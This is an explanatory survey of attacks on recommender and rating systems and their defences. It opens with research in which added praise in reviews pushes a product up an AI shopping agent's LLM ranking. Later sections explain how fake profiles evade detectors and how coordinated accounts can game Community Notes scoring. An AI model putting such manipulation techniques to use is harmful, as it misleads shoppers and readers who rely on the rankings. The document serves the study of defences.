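An AI shopping agent may also read customer reviews, and it can treat repeated praise as evidence. For *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) collected 131,459 reviews from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao. In a sample of them, only about 20 percent of the text described concrete product features. The researchers then added a sentence of general praise to some reviews of the product that a model had ranked last. The more reviews they altered, the higher the product ranked, although the praise added no new evidence. A real attacker would have to post or buy those reviews, so this attack again involves some of the cost of fake accounts.

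The part of ANTIDOTE that deals with reviews works in three steps:

1. A language model extracts each statement that links a feature to an observation, such as a kettle's noise level, and discards general praise and complaints.
2. It merges statements that mean the same thing, however customers worded them.
3. The ranker sees only whether anyone made each positive or negative statement, and not how many people did.

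Adding praise to every review of the last-placed product raised it only two places. When the attacker knew how the defence worked and wrote the praise accordingly, the product climbed five places with GPT-5.5 as the ranker and seven with the open model Qwen3.5. Without the merging step, ordinary praise had raised it 13 and 17 places respectively.

Invented claims about features were more effective. The table shows how many places the last-placed product gained when GPT-5.5 ranked lists of about 50 products.

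| Share of reviews with an invented claim | No defence | SCI-Defense | ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| 60% | 28 | 23 | 13 |
| 100% | 40 | 32 | 14 |

ANTIDOTE limits the effect of repeating a false claim, but the first instance still counts because nothing checks whether it is true. SCI-Defense did worse here, though Yu and colleagues had designed it for listings and Hou and colleagues had to adapt it to reviews.

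ANTIDOTE doesn't flag anyone, so it has no false-alarm rate. Hou and colleagues instead measured recommendation quality without an attack. With the review step alone, the share of suitable products in the top ten on Taobao rose from 56.0 to 57.1 percent, as judged by another AI model for invented shoppers. The extra reading increased the amount of text the models processed by about 70 percent and the response time from 20 to 23 seconds. A site could prepare the summaries in advance.

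The summary can harm honest sellers because it ignores how many customers make each statement. If 200 customers call a kettle quiet and one calls it noisy, it records one positive and one negative statement. In an average rating, the 200 would outweigh the one. A rival could therefore add a defect to the summary with a single false review, however many honest customers disagree. Hou and colleagues tested only attacks that promote products, so their results don't show how much damage such a review would do.

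## Finding and removing manipulated signals

An operator can look for false signals and stop counting them. Fake profiles may contain ratings that few real people would give, or resemble one another too closely, and the operator's records may show that supposedly unrelated customers share a phone or a bank card. Every detector also flags some honest accounts. These can make up most of the accounts it flags, because honest accounts usually far outnumber fakes.

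### Scoring one profile at a time

The earliest detectors calculate a few statistics for each profile and look for unusual values. One of them, rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA), measures how far a user's ratings lie from the average and gives more weight to items with few ratings:

RDMA(u) = (1/n(u)) · Σ |r(u,i) − r̄(i)| / m(i)

The sum runs over the n(u) items that user u has rated. The average rating of item i is r̄(i), and m(i) is the number of ratings it has.

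Suppose a genuine user has rated 50 films that have 200 ratings each, and every rating differs from the film's average by 0.8 points. The user's score is 0.8/200, or 0.004. An attacker's profile also contains 50 ratings, one for the target and 49 for fillers picked at random from the catalogue. The target and ten of the fillers have only five ratings each, and the other fillers have 200. The fake profile rates the target two points above its average. Even if its filler ratings are as close to the averages as the genuine user's, its score is 0.043, almost 11 times as high. Dividing by the square of m(i) instead raises the ratio to about 400, and Williams found this version the most informative of the statistics he studied.

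A real person who loves obscure films also gets a high score. General statistics could not reliably separate fakes from people with unusual tastes, especially when profiles were short, so the DePaul group added tests for particular types of attack. One test, for average-model fakes, treats each top-rated film in a profile as the possible target and checks how closely the other ratings follow the films' averages. Real people's ratings differ from those averages more often. Another test, for segment attacks, subtracts the average of a user's other ratings from the average of the top ones. The horror profile described earlier, with 5 for four films and 1 for 50 others, has a gap of 4, the largest possible. A third test counts how many suspicious profiles seem to promote the same item.

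In a 2006 experiment, Williams and colleagues trained a decision tree, a classifier that works through a series of yes-or-no questions, on segment attacks aimed at one audience and tested it on attacks aimed at another. On average, it found all nine fakes and wrongly flagged 0.7 genuine users out of 943. A broader classifier in Williams's thesis, trained on a mix of recipes and profile lengths, wrongly flagged about 3 percent of genuine users, or about 28 people, three times the number of fakes in a 1 percent attack. Excluding them raised the average prediction error only from 0.774 to 0.777, a difference that could be due to chance. An operator who watches only accuracy would therefore not notice how many genuine users the detector had excluded.

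### Groups that are too alike

One unusual profile may belong to a real person with unusual tastes, but 50 profiles that are unusual in the same way were probably created by the same person. Principal component analysis (PCA) makes such groups easier to see by finding the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a large table of ratings. In film ratings, one pattern might separate horror fans from people who avoid horror, and another might separate people who like blockbusters from those who prefer foreign films. A few numbers then describe how strongly each user follows each pattern. These numbers vary widely among real people but tend to be similar among fake profiles generated the same way, so a detector can flag accounts whose numbers nearly match another account's.

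A well-known 2009 method by Mehta and Nejdl uses PCA to analyse how users' ratings vary together. It flags the users who contribute least to the main patterns, because fake ratings scattered around the averages express little taste. PCA needs no labelled examples of fakes, but someone has to decide how similar users must be to count as suspicious. *Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* (2024) recommends a very high threshold for the correlation between users, since a low one flags genuine profiles. *Shilling Attack Detection* looks for clusters of profiles with similar properties in their filler ratings.

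Other methods search for a group of accounts and items with unusually many ratings between them. FRAUDAR, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published in 2016, measures a group's density as its number of ratings divided by its number of accounts and items. Suppose a site has a million accounts, 100,000 products and 20 million ratings, a density of about 18. If a seller of reviews uses the same 500 accounts for 50 clients' products, those accounts and products share 25,000 ratings, a density of about 45. FRAUDAR starts with the whole site, repeatedly removes whichever account or product leaves the remaining group densest, and reports the densest group it finds.

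Keen customers and bestsellers also form dense groups, so FRAUDAR gives less weight to ratings of popular products. Each rating of a product with d ratings gets a weight of 1/log(d + 5), so a rating counts about half as much on a product with 100,000 ratings as on one with 500. The seller cannot hide the group by having the 500 accounts rate bestsellers too, because the 25,000 ratings between the accounts and the clients' products remain.

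CopyCatch and SynchroTrap, both built for Facebook, also use the timing of actions. CopyCatch (2013) looks for accounts that liked the same pages at about the same times. Members of a fan club may like the same ten pages over several years, but they rarely like each page on the same afternoon. SynchroTrap (2014) compares accounts in pairs and counts two actions as a match if they had the same target and happened close together. The similarity of a pair is the number of matches divided by the total number of actions the two accounts took, with each match counted once. If one account took 40 actions and the other 50, and 30 match, the similarity is 30/(40 + 50 − 30), or 0.5. SynchroTrap then joins similar pairs into clusters and looks for large ones.

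These methods have little to detect in small campaigns. If 32 accounts each rate one product and nothing else, their density is below one. The methods work best against sellers who use the same accounts for many clients. At ten cents an account, a seller with 100 clients who each want 50 votes could serve them all with the same 50 accounts for $5, or with 5,000 separate accounts for $500. Detecting reuse therefore raises the seller's costs even if some campaigns escape. But honest users also act together, for example when fans vote for a song on its release day.

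### Records that outsiders cannot see

An attacker can study public ratings and adjust fake profiles to match them, but usually cannot see what the site records about its visitors. The operator may find 40 accounts on one phone, or one bank card used by 40 supposedly unrelated customers. To escape these checks, an attacker has to pay for separate devices and cards. Where users have friends on the site, the operator can also use the links between them to find fake accounts, as SybilRank does.

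These records are much less useful for finding paid reviewers. The people in the Amazon review groups were real customers who could use their own phones and cards and got their refunds through PayPal. Shared devices and addresses can also mislead the operator, because families share tablets and students share a university's internet connection.

Public pages show roughly when ratings appeared, but the operator knows the exact times. Williams considered a profile with 100 ratings in one minute almost certainly fake. He also tested a way to find the periods in which an item is under attack. The software calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the item's n earlier ratings, which it assumes are honest, and raises an alarm for a push attack if the average rating in a new period is higher than

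μ + z · σ/√n

where z sets how strict the test is. With 100 earlier ratings, a mean of 3.5, a standard deviation of 1 and z at 1.96, the limit is 3.7. Because n counts the earlier ratings and not those in the new period, items with few new ratings will set off many false alarms. If a film gets four honest ratings in the new period, their average will exceed 3.7 more than a third of the time. Williams treated these alarms as a reason to look more closely, so a mistake costs less than wrongly removing a user.

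He also compared each film's average with those of similar films. Small attacks on films that already had high ratings were hard to find this way, because a few more ratings of five look like honest praise. Any method that relies on timing has trouble with slow attacks. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) notes that such methods assume attacks come in a short burst, and that their results depend on the chosen interval length.

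### How honest users come to outnumber fakes

Suppose 1 percent of a site's million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 95 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes but also flags 19,800 of the 990,000 honest accounts. Only about 32 percent of the flagged accounts are fake, so suspending them all would punish about two honest customers for every fake account. If only 0.1 percent of accounts were fake, fewer than 5 percent of the flagged accounts would be fake.

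In the first case, the site would have to cut its false alarms from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent for nine in ten flagged accounts to be fake. A second check can achieve the same result if it confirms 90 percent of the flagged fakes and clears 95 percent of the flagged honest accounts, which leaves 8,550 fakes and 990 honest accounts. But the second check has to use different evidence, because a person whose ratings look odd on one statistic will probably look odd on a similar one. Checking all 29,300 flagged accounts by hand would take about 84 hours at the speed Cao and colleagues calculated for staff at the social network Tuenti. Fake raters are probably harder to recognise than Tuenti's fakes, most of which were sending spam.

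Detectors are more likely to mistake people with unusual tastes for attackers. Collaborative filtering is particularly useful for these people because it can find others who share their tastes, so when a detector removes one of them, the others lose one of their few neighbours. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Recommendation*, a survey of attacks and defences, point out that detectors tuned to catch more fakes may also remove genuine data and leave the recommender with less to learn from.

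### Why sites discount signals silently

A site can reduce the influence of suspicious accounts instead of removing them. In an early proposal that Williams adopted, the recommender multiplies the similarity between two users by 1 − P, where P is the estimated probability that the neighbour is fake. An account with a 32 percent chance of being fake would keep 68 percent of its influence. In his tests, Williams got the best results by ignoring flagged profiles completely. Those tests measured prediction error and prediction shift, neither of which measures the harm to a person whose ratings are ignored.

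Sites have good reason to discount signals without telling anyone. An attacker whose account is suspended knows it is lost and can try to work out how it was detected. If the account still seems to work, the attacker may keep paying for signals that have no effect. Delayed or misleading feedback also makes it harder to adjust an attack by trial and error. Discounting does less harm than suspension to an honest person who is wrongly flagged, because they keep the account and its purchase history.

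A site that displays exact counts can't easily hide that it is discounting votes, because an attacker can cast a vote and see whether the number changes. The site could display the vote and leave it out of the ranking, but other visitors would then see the inflated count, which can influence their votes. Users also can't appeal a penalty they don't know about, so the operator receives few complaints that would reveal its mistakes.

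### Graph networks and language models

Many recent detectors learn what fakes look like instead of relying on statistics that researchers chose. Some use a graph neural network, which represents accounts and items as points in a network and repeatedly combines each account's description with those of its neighbours. Its classification of an account therefore depends partly on the accounts and items around it.

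Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SemanticShield*, used a language model to judge whether a person's choices make sense together. Their detector works in two stages:

1. A cheap filter picks out accounts that are very similar to another account after PCA, and accounts that chose an unusually large share of unpopular items.
2. A language model reads the titles and descriptions of the items each of these accounts chose and decides whether the account is real or fake.

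The SemanticShield paper first uses a large open model, Llama-3-70B, without further training. The SemanticShield detector uses a much smaller model, trained by reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts and penalises missed fakes more than false alarms. The paper tests it on film, news and clothing data, adding fake users equal to 1 percent of the number of genuine users. The table shows average results over six kinds of attack. The "fake among flagged" columns apply those results to a site where 1 percent of accounts are fake. Catch the Black Sheep traces how suspicion spreads from known fakes, and GAGE and DGA-MFCA look for suspicious groups in graphs.

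| Detector | Films: fakes found | Films: honest users flagged | Films: fake among flagged | Clothing: fakes found | Clothing: honest users flagged | Clothing: fake among flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 21% | 16.8% | 1% | 26% | 31.7% | 1% |
| Catch the Black Sheep | 95% | 1.6% | 38% | 77% | 1.8% | 31% |
| GAGE | 40% | 24.9% | 2% | 89% | 6.5% | 12% |
| DGA-MFCA | 59% | 10.1% | 6% | 65% | 7.7% | 8% |
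| Llama-3-70B | 93% | 0.7% | 57% | 92% | 2.3% | 29% |
| SemanticShield | 100% | 0.07% | 94% | 99.7% | 0.5% | 66% |

SemanticShield is the only method whose flagged accounts would be mostly fake on both kinds of data. The older methods were also more uneven than their averages suggest. On the film data, PCA found 53 percent of the random-model fakes and 75 percent of the bandwagon ones, but none from the four newer attacks. GAGE found every bandwagon fake but no random-model ones.

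The test conditions favoured SemanticShield. Li and colleagues trained it on fake users from the same six attack methods they used in the test. It also found at least 96 percent of the fakes from two methods it had not seen, which is better evidence that it generalises. But each fake had as many interactions as the average genuine user, and the clothing data covered only the 10,560 most active of about 2.5 million customers, so the model had a lot of data on each user. It would have less evidence about a customer with three purchases, and it might misjudge a family that shares one account. Attackers could also use a language model to invent shoppers whose choices make sense together.

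In a 2026 test reported in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues ran five detectors, one of them a graph neural network, on a small film dataset. The detectors found 74 to 89 percent of the fakes from an earlier attack directed by a language model, but only 30 to 35 percent of those from the team's own attack, which adapts as it proceeds. The accuracy and precision figures imply that about half of the accounts in the second test were fake and that the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the genuine users, so they did worse than guessing. The test shows that detectors can fail badly against an unfamiliar attack, but it was too unlike a real site to show how many fakes they would miss there.

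### Detectors tested on home-made attacks

Almost all of these results come from fake users that the researchers created. Most public datasets do not label fake users, so researchers usually assume that everyone in the original data is genuine and add their own attackers. Cheng and colleagues warn that these simulated attacks may not resemble real ones. Another survey, *Attacks and detections in recommender systems* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found that existing defences rarely deal with real unlabelled data.

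A detector trained this way may learn to recognise the software that generated the fakes. Williams trained a decision tree to separate fake profiles from genuine ones and to identify the method used to generate each fake, and it was right 97 percent of the time. That is impressive if attackers use those methods, but it doesn't show how the tree would perform against attackers who invent their own.

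The assumption that the original users are all honest can also distort the results. The clothing data in the table come from Amazon reviews, and Amazon sellers buy reviews. If some of the supposedly honest users were paid, the evaluation would count a detector's correct flags on them as false alarms. During training, the detector would learn to treat paid reviewers as honest customers.

Unsupervised methods such as PCA train without labels, and semi-supervised ones use a few labelled accounts together with many unlabelled ones. Researchers still need reliable labels to measure how well either kind works. Some studies have obtained labels from real platforms. He and colleagues identified products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers on Facebook, and Cao and colleagues had accounts on Tuenti inspected by hand. Researchers could also buy signals for a business of their own, as Which? did,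 and see how many a detector finds. But such samples include only the sellers or accounts that someone found, and the most careful attackers are the least likely to be found.

### When the attacker knows the detector

Attackers can disguise fake profiles by changing the features a detector measures. Williams tested three disguises: adding random noise to the filler ratings, shifting them all up or down, and rating the target item 4 instead of 5. The third made little difference to detection. The first two reduced the share of average-model fakes that his classifier found by more than 37 percent when profiles were short. Without a detector, these disguised fakes moved predictions nearly as far as undisguised ones.

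The disguises worked best on short profiles. These profiles lose most of their influence under the correction for few shared films that Lam and Riedl's system used. When Williams combined this correction with his classifier, the largest prediction shift among the attacks he tested was 0.06 points, compared with 0.86 under the basic method. He cautioned that the combination might work less well against fakes that rate popular films.

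Williams and colleagues hoped that detection would force attackers into a damaging compromise. More realistic fakes have less influence, so the attacker needs more of them, and large attacks are conspicuous. This works less well for poorly rated items. If a site uses a plain average, raising an item with 40 ratings from 3.2 to 3.75 takes 18 five-star fakes or 88 four-star ones. Raising one with as many ratings from 2 to 3 takes 20 or 40, so disguise requires far fewer extra fakes.

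How much an attacker must give up to avoid detection depends on what the detector measures. Adding noise to the filler ratings barely weakens the attack, because it doesn't depend on their exact values. Hiding that many accounts favoured the same product is much harder, because that is what raises its rating. The attacker can spread the ratings over months, which delays the benefit, or use each account only once, which requires more accounts. Attackers therefore give up more to evade detectors that look for shared targets and reused accounts than to evade those that look for odd rating habits. But newer attacks don't always weaken as they become harder to detect. The attack by Nguyen and colleagues didn't, although the detectors they tested had not been designed for it.

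An attacker who knows how a site responds to manipulation can also use that response to harm a rival. If the site lowers the position of any product with an obvious burst of fake praise, the attacker can buy fake praise for the rival's product. Ignoring the suspicious ratings is safer than punishing the product, because the rival then loses nothing. But sellers who buy reviews for their own products then lose only what they paid for them. To justify a penalty, the site needs evidence that connects the seller to the purchase, such as the recruitment posts that He and colleagues found on Facebook.

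## Rules that limit what false signals can do

An operator can choose an aggregation rule that caps the damage from fake accounts without having to identify them. Max-flow, which scores people by how much trust can reach them from one starting point, does this for links. Since 2007, researchers have proved several limits for ratings and votes. The proofs establish exactly how much an attacker can achieve, but only under assumptions that real sites may not meet.

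### Predictions that recover as a user rates more

Van Roy and Yan (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, asked how far predictions can go wrong if a share r of the accounts in a recommender's data are fake. Their answer covers a family of algorithms that they call linear. Such an algorithm uses the records to give a probability to every complete list of ratings x that a person might hold, and combines honest and fake records in proportion to their numbers:

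P(x, all data) = (1 − r) · P(x, honest data) + r · P(x, fake data)

It then predicts a user's next rating from this mixture, given the ratings the user has already entered.

Suppose r is 10 percent, so the fake records start with 10 percent of the weight. Based on the honest records, Alice will like each film in a certain group with probability 0.8. Based on the fakes, the probability is 0.2. The first prediction is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74. If she likes the first film, which was four times as probable under the honest records, the weight on the fakes drops to 2.7 percent and the next prediction is 0.78. If she dislikes it, the weight on the fakes rises to 31 percent. But if her taste matches the honest records, she will like about four in five of these films, so the fakes will lose weight over time.

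Van Roy and Yan measured distortion by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, which is zero when the two agree. Averaged over the first n items that a user rates, they proved that

distortion ≤ (1/n) · ln(1/(1 − r))

The mixture gives the honest probabilities a weight of 1 − r, so any list of ratings is at most 1/(1 − r) times as probable under the honest data alone as under the mixture. The distortion of the whole list is therefore at most ln(1/(1 − r)), however many items the user rates. This distortion is the sum of the distortions of the successive predictions, so the average over n predictions is at most ln(1/(1 − r))/n.

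For a system that predicts only whether a user will like an item, the share of correct predictions falls by at most

√(ln(1/(1 − r))/(2n))

When 10 percent of the data is fake and the user has given 21 ratings, the system's accuracy falls by five percentage points, for example from 80 to 75 percent. If half the data were fake, the user would have to give 139 ratings for the same protection.

The bound holds whatever the fake profiles contain, even if the attackers know the algorithm and every honest rating. But it assumes that Alice's ratings follow the algorithm's predictions from honest data. It limits only the average error over the items she rates, so an attacker who cares about one product can concentrate all the permitted error on it. With 10 percent of the data fake, the theorem allows a typical error of about 0.9 stars in a single prediction on a five-star scale.

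Nearest-neighbour methods, which predict from the users most similar to Alice, have no such bound. When a prediction is wrong, the fakes that caused it may stay among her neighbours while honest users drop out. Van Roy and Yan built an example in which honest people all like the odd-numbered products and dislike the even-numbered ones, but each has rated only some of them. For every honest record, the attacker adds a copy that keeps its ratings and fills in the missing ones with the opposite of what honest people think. However many products Alice rates, a third of her nearest neighbours for the next odd-numbered product are copies with the wrong rating, so the system predicts two thirds instead of one. The average distortion stays at 0.24 on a scale from zero to one, while the bound for linear algorithms is below that from the seventh rating on.

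Van Roy and Yan also tested three algorithms on Netflix ratings of 500 films by 4,000 users, adding fake profiles to make up 10, 30 or 50 percent of the data. The fake profiles gave top ratings to half of the films. The nearest-neighbour method far exceeded the bound. A linear method stayed below it, as did a statistical method that behaves like a linear one when data are plentiful. For users with long histories, the nearest-neighbour method also made the largest prediction errors, so the more robust methods were not less accurate. None of the three was competitive with Netflix's own system, though they had not been tuned for that.

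One linear method treats a missing rating as if it could have been any value on the scale, so it predicts a rating near the middle for an item that few people have rated. This limits the effect of a few fake ratings, but it also makes a good new product look mediocre until many people have rated it.

### Influence that raters have to earn

Van Roy and Yan's bound depends on the share of fake accounts, which the operator doesn't know. A rule in Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) limits each account's influence according to that account's record, so it needs no assumption about how many raters are honest.

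Suppose the system is making predictions for Alice. Whenever Bob rates an item, the system notes how much his rating changed her prediction. If Alice later rates the item herself, the system can check whether Bob brought the prediction closer to her opinion or pushed it away. Their algorithm, the influence limiter, then scales down Bob's effect on the next item so that the most harm he could do is

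his past help + c/n

In this formula, n is the number of fake raters the operator wants to withstand, and c is the total damage they may do together. Each account can do at most c/n of net harm, so n accounts can do at most c.

If the operator allows 1,000 fake accounts to do a total damage of 1, each new account can add at most 0.001 to the error. An attacker can gain influence by rating honestly and use it later for a false rating, but the account's total harm to Alice can exceed its total help by at most that initial 0.001. Rating honestly is also the best way to gain influence, so the limits create no new incentive to lie.

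The drawback of this protection is that the system mostly ignores honest newcomers until they have a record. Resnick and Sami proved that the total information lost per honest rater, across all the items they rate, grows at most in proportion to log(n/c). A simplified case shows where the logarithm comes from. If each useful rating doubled Bob's allowance, he would need ten of them to get from 0.001 to 1. Preparing for a million fakes instead of a thousand would raise that only to 20.

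They also proved that no equally robust rule can do better in order of magnitude. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. If 1,000 fakes each toss a coin to decide whether Alice will like ten items, about one of them will be right on all ten. That fake's record matches an informed rater's, so a rule that counts people's ratings after ten correct ones will count the fake's too. With more fakes, the longest lucky streak grows, so the rule must require a longer record from everyone. If the number of fakes is unlimited, a robust rule must discard everything that honest raters contribute. Conitzer's result for voting is nearly as restrictive. A rule that withstands free extra accounts can use the votes only when everybody agrees.

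Resnick and Sami acknowledged that the guarantee counts only the immediate change a rating makes to a prediction, and ignores how the rating affects predictions after more ratings arrive. A fake rating might barely move the current prediction but change which other users the algorithm treats as similar to a user, and so distort that user's later predictions. Attackers can plan for this because many collaborative filtering algorithms are well known.

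The limits also depend on Alice rating items herself, because otherwise the system can't tell whether Bob helped her. The rule works for one person at a time, or for a group that gets identical recommendations. How to safely pool the experience of different people was still an open problem.

### A guarantee for every honest group at once

People with different tastes need different recommendations, so a rule that protects the average user may still serve a minority badly. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano 2014; published at COLT 2016) gives a guarantee that holds for every group of honest users at once.

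In his model, N users meet in pairs over T rounds. The two users in a pair decide whether to interact, and each learns only their own gain or loss, which is never larger than ρ. A group is honest if its members follow the protocol. For every such group, Christiano proved that

group's payoff ≥ its payoff from dealing only with its own members − O(ρ · ∛(N·T²))

The O means that the formula omits a constant factor. The protocol works without information about who belongs to the group, and the honest users can be a small minority. The guarantee can cover both horror fans and silent comedy fans, even if each group would hate the other's recommendations.

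Christiano applies this to recommendations by treating films or restaurants as users who always agree to interact and never gain or lose. The horror fans then do nearly as well as if they had known in advance which films would please them on average and had watched only those.

His main example is a community whose members can do each other favours. A favour costs the giver 1 and benefits the receiver by more than that on average, but sometimes it brings nothing. If Bob reports no benefit from Alice's favour, he may be lying, she may have done nothing, or they may have been unlucky, and other members can't tell which. Over k rounds per user, the shortfall per honest user is at most of order ρ · k^(2/3)/α, where α is the honest share of the community. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the community, and the bound per round halves when there are eight times as many rounds.

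The guarantee still takes a long time to become useful. If half the members are honest and a favour brings 4 in half of the cases, each user needs about 4,096 rounds, ignoring the constant factor, before the guaranteed payoff rises above zero. Christiano thought the shortfall could probably be reduced to the order of ρ · √(N·T), which would cut this to 256 rounds. He proved that no protocol can do better than that, because honest users must lose something to gather enough evidence to identify the others.

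The protocol works through a central planner:

1. The planner keeps a table with a probability for each pair of users, and lets them interact with that probability. All the probabilities start at 1.
2. After each interaction, a learning algorithm uses the payoffs so far to choose two kinds of adjustment. A "join" raises the probabilities for some pairs, and a "cut" lowers them for others.
3. The planner applies the adjustments to the table in small steps.

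The proof is by contradiction. If some honest group did much worse than it could on its own, then one simple adjustment, joining all its members to each other and cutting them off from everyone else, would have helped a lot. But the learning algorithm guarantees results nearly as good as those of the best fixed adjustment, so no such large improvement is possible. Hence no honest group can do much worse than it could on its own.

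In the favour example only one side gains from each interaction, so the protocol also gives every user a balance in a digital currency and moves money from the user who gained to the one who did the favour. It counts a user's payoff plus the change in the logarithm of their balance, so the same withdrawal counts for more when the balance is lower. This limits the damage from users who take favours without returning them. A balance can never reach zero, so honest users don't have to stop dealing with each other because one has run out.

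Christiano described the protocol as far from practical. It needs heavy computation, handles one interaction at a time, and assumes verifiable identities. It also helps users decide whether to deal with a particular merchant, not which of a hundred merchants is best. Honest users have a short-term reason to understate their gains, because their payments depend on what they report. The protocol limits the harm from each dishonest user, but every fake account adds to the total, so it doesn't discourage someone who can create accounts freely. He suggested asking new users for a deposit large enough to cover the harm they might do.

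### Voting among many recommenders

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that works with any recommendation algorithm. It draws many random subsets of the users and trains a separate recommender on each one. Each recommender then votes for items to show the users in its subset, by default one item per user. Each user's final list consists of the ten items with the most votes for that user.

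If there are few fakes, many of the subsets will contain none. Among 1,000 accounts of which ten are fake, a random subset of 50 misses all the fakes about 60 percent of the time. The fakes can change only the votes of recommenders trained on at least one of them. If an item's lead is larger than those recommenders could overturn, it stays on Alice's list whatever ratings the fakes give. PORE uses this to calculate a certificate for each user, which guarantees a minimum number of good recommendations as long as the number of fakes stays within a given limit. Training a recommender on every possible subset is impossible in practice, so PORE estimates the vote shares from a sample, and allows a 0.1 percent chance that any user's certificate is wrong.

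The subset size sets the balance between accuracy and protection. A subset of 200 out of the same 1,000 accounts avoids all ten fakes only about 11 percent of the time, but a recommender trained on 200 accounts has more data to learn from. In the tests, larger subsets gave better certificates against a few fakes, while smaller ones gave certificates that held against more fakes.

The table shows results without an attack, measured as the share of the ten recommended films that users had rated in data held back for testing. PORE used subsets of 300 users on the smaller MovieLens dataset and 1,000 on the larger one. BPR is the ranking version of matrix factorisation described earlier.

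| Ratings in the data | Algorithm | One recommender trained on all users | PORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Item-based | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 | BPR | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| 1 million | Item-based | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| 1 million | BPR | 32.4% | 36.3% |

PORE lost little accuracy, and with BPR on the larger dataset it gained some. It needs far more computing, as the main tests trained 100,000 recommenders. Jia and colleagues reduced the number to 1,000 for a dataset of 10 million ratings.

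The certificates cover attacks that try to make recommendations worse in general, not attacks that promote a chosen item. Even if nine of Alice's ten recommendations are certain to survive, the tenth could still be the product that a seller is promoting. Jia and colleagues left a certificate against promotion to future work. When fakes make up a large share of the accounts, the guarantee can fall to zero. The calculation also starts from clean data, which an operator can't be sure of having if its data already contain fakes.

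This weakness comes partly from the pessimistic assumption that a fake user may rate every film in the catalogue. Jia and colleagues suggested that limiting the number of ratings per account would allow stronger certificates.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, uses a similar rule. Contributors write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Computer scientists call this bridging. Meta, TikTok and Google have started similar programmes. By January 2025, contributors on X had cast 126.9 million ratings on 1.85 million notes, and about 8 percent of the notes had qualified for display.

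The core of the system is matrix factorisation with one number for each person's viewpoint. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula for the rating that user u is expected to give note n:

r(u,n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) · f(n)

Here μ is the average level of all ratings, i(u) is the user's leniency, and f(u) and f(n) are the viewpoints of the user and the note, which in practice mostly reflect political orientation. The note's score, i(n), is the support that shared viewpoints and lenient raters don't explain. X shows a note if its score is above 0.40. The fitting process penalises large scores five times as heavily as large viewpoint values, so support from one side goes mostly into the viewpoint term.

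To see the effect in a simplified calculation, suppose all raters have average leniency and sit at either −0.5 or 0.5 on the viewpoint scale, and μ is 0.17, its value in X's data.

| Ratings that the note receives | Score i(n) | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on both sides says helpful | 0.72 | Yes |
| Only one side rates it, and everyone says helpful | 0.35 | No |
| One side says helpful, the other not helpful | 0.29 | No |

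In this example, a thousand friends who share a viewpoint have no more effect than ten. A coordinated group that wants to promote a note therefore has to look like two opposing camps.

Selvam and colleagues at Stanford and X showed that an attacker can fake an account's viewpoint, because it depends only on how the account has rated notes. They trained a small model to predict a note's score and viewpoint from its text. Each of 100 simulated accounts then rated 100 existing notes, always choosing the rating closest to what a person with the intended viewpoint would give. The accounts ended up spread from −0.4 to 0.4 on the viewpoint scale. These accounts then only have to rate the target note as helpful.

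The researchers used real notes less than two weeks old to estimate how many ratings this takes, because X fixes a note's status after that. Assuming the attacker can use viewpoints from −1 to 1, up to 10.7 percent of the notes with below-median scores needed fewer than ten extra ratings to pass 0.40. With the range that the simulated accounts reached, the figure was 7.0 percent. The attack mainly helps notes that already have a fair amount of support. Among the lowest-scoring quarter, at most 1 percent could pass with fewer than ten extra ratings, and none of the notes that contributors had clearly rejected could.

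They also found that rating a note "not helpful" can raise its score. The score is in effect the height, at viewpoint zero, of the straight line that best fits the note's ratings when they are plotted against the raters' viewpoints. If all the existing raters are at −0.5 and like the note, a negative rating from someone at −1 tilts the line upwards towards the centre, raising its height at zero.

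Selvam and colleagues estimated that pushing one note costs $30.50. Nearly all of that is for ten prepaid phone plans at $3 a month, because contributors have to verify a number from a trusted carrier. An ordinary X verification costs ten cents on average. The estimate excludes the labour of building a history for each account. At their rate of five cents a rating, 100 ratings on each of ten accounts would add $50, though the attacker can reuse the accounts.

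These results apply only to the core formula. X also looks for accounts that rate the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. The attack is designed to meet the last requirement, but reusing the same accounts makes them easier for the other two checks to detect. A displayed note also attracts more ratings from real contributors, which can lead to its removal.

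After the study, X added a check against the attack. Contributors choose most of the notes they rate, but X also asks some of them to rate particular notes. The system now recalculates each note's score using only the ratings X requested, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. If X asked a random 1 percent of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would cost around $3,000 a month.

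Raters can also attack the system by blocking good notes. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Once about 12 percent of all raters were dishonest and marked helpful notes of every viewpoint as unhelpful, only unhelpful notes appeared.

The collapse happened because the algorithm removes raters whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two thirds of the time. This filter worked while dishonest raters were rare. Beyond about 12 percent, they changed the verdicts, so their ratings looked accurate.

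Colluding raters had to make up about 20 percent of all raters to block every helpful note from one viewpoint, and notes from the other viewpoint were unaffected. The threshold fell to as little as 5 percent when honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side. Even with no dishonest raters, the algorithm failed to show more than 30 percent of helpful notes in the best of the large simulations, so an attacker who blocks a few more may be hard to notice.

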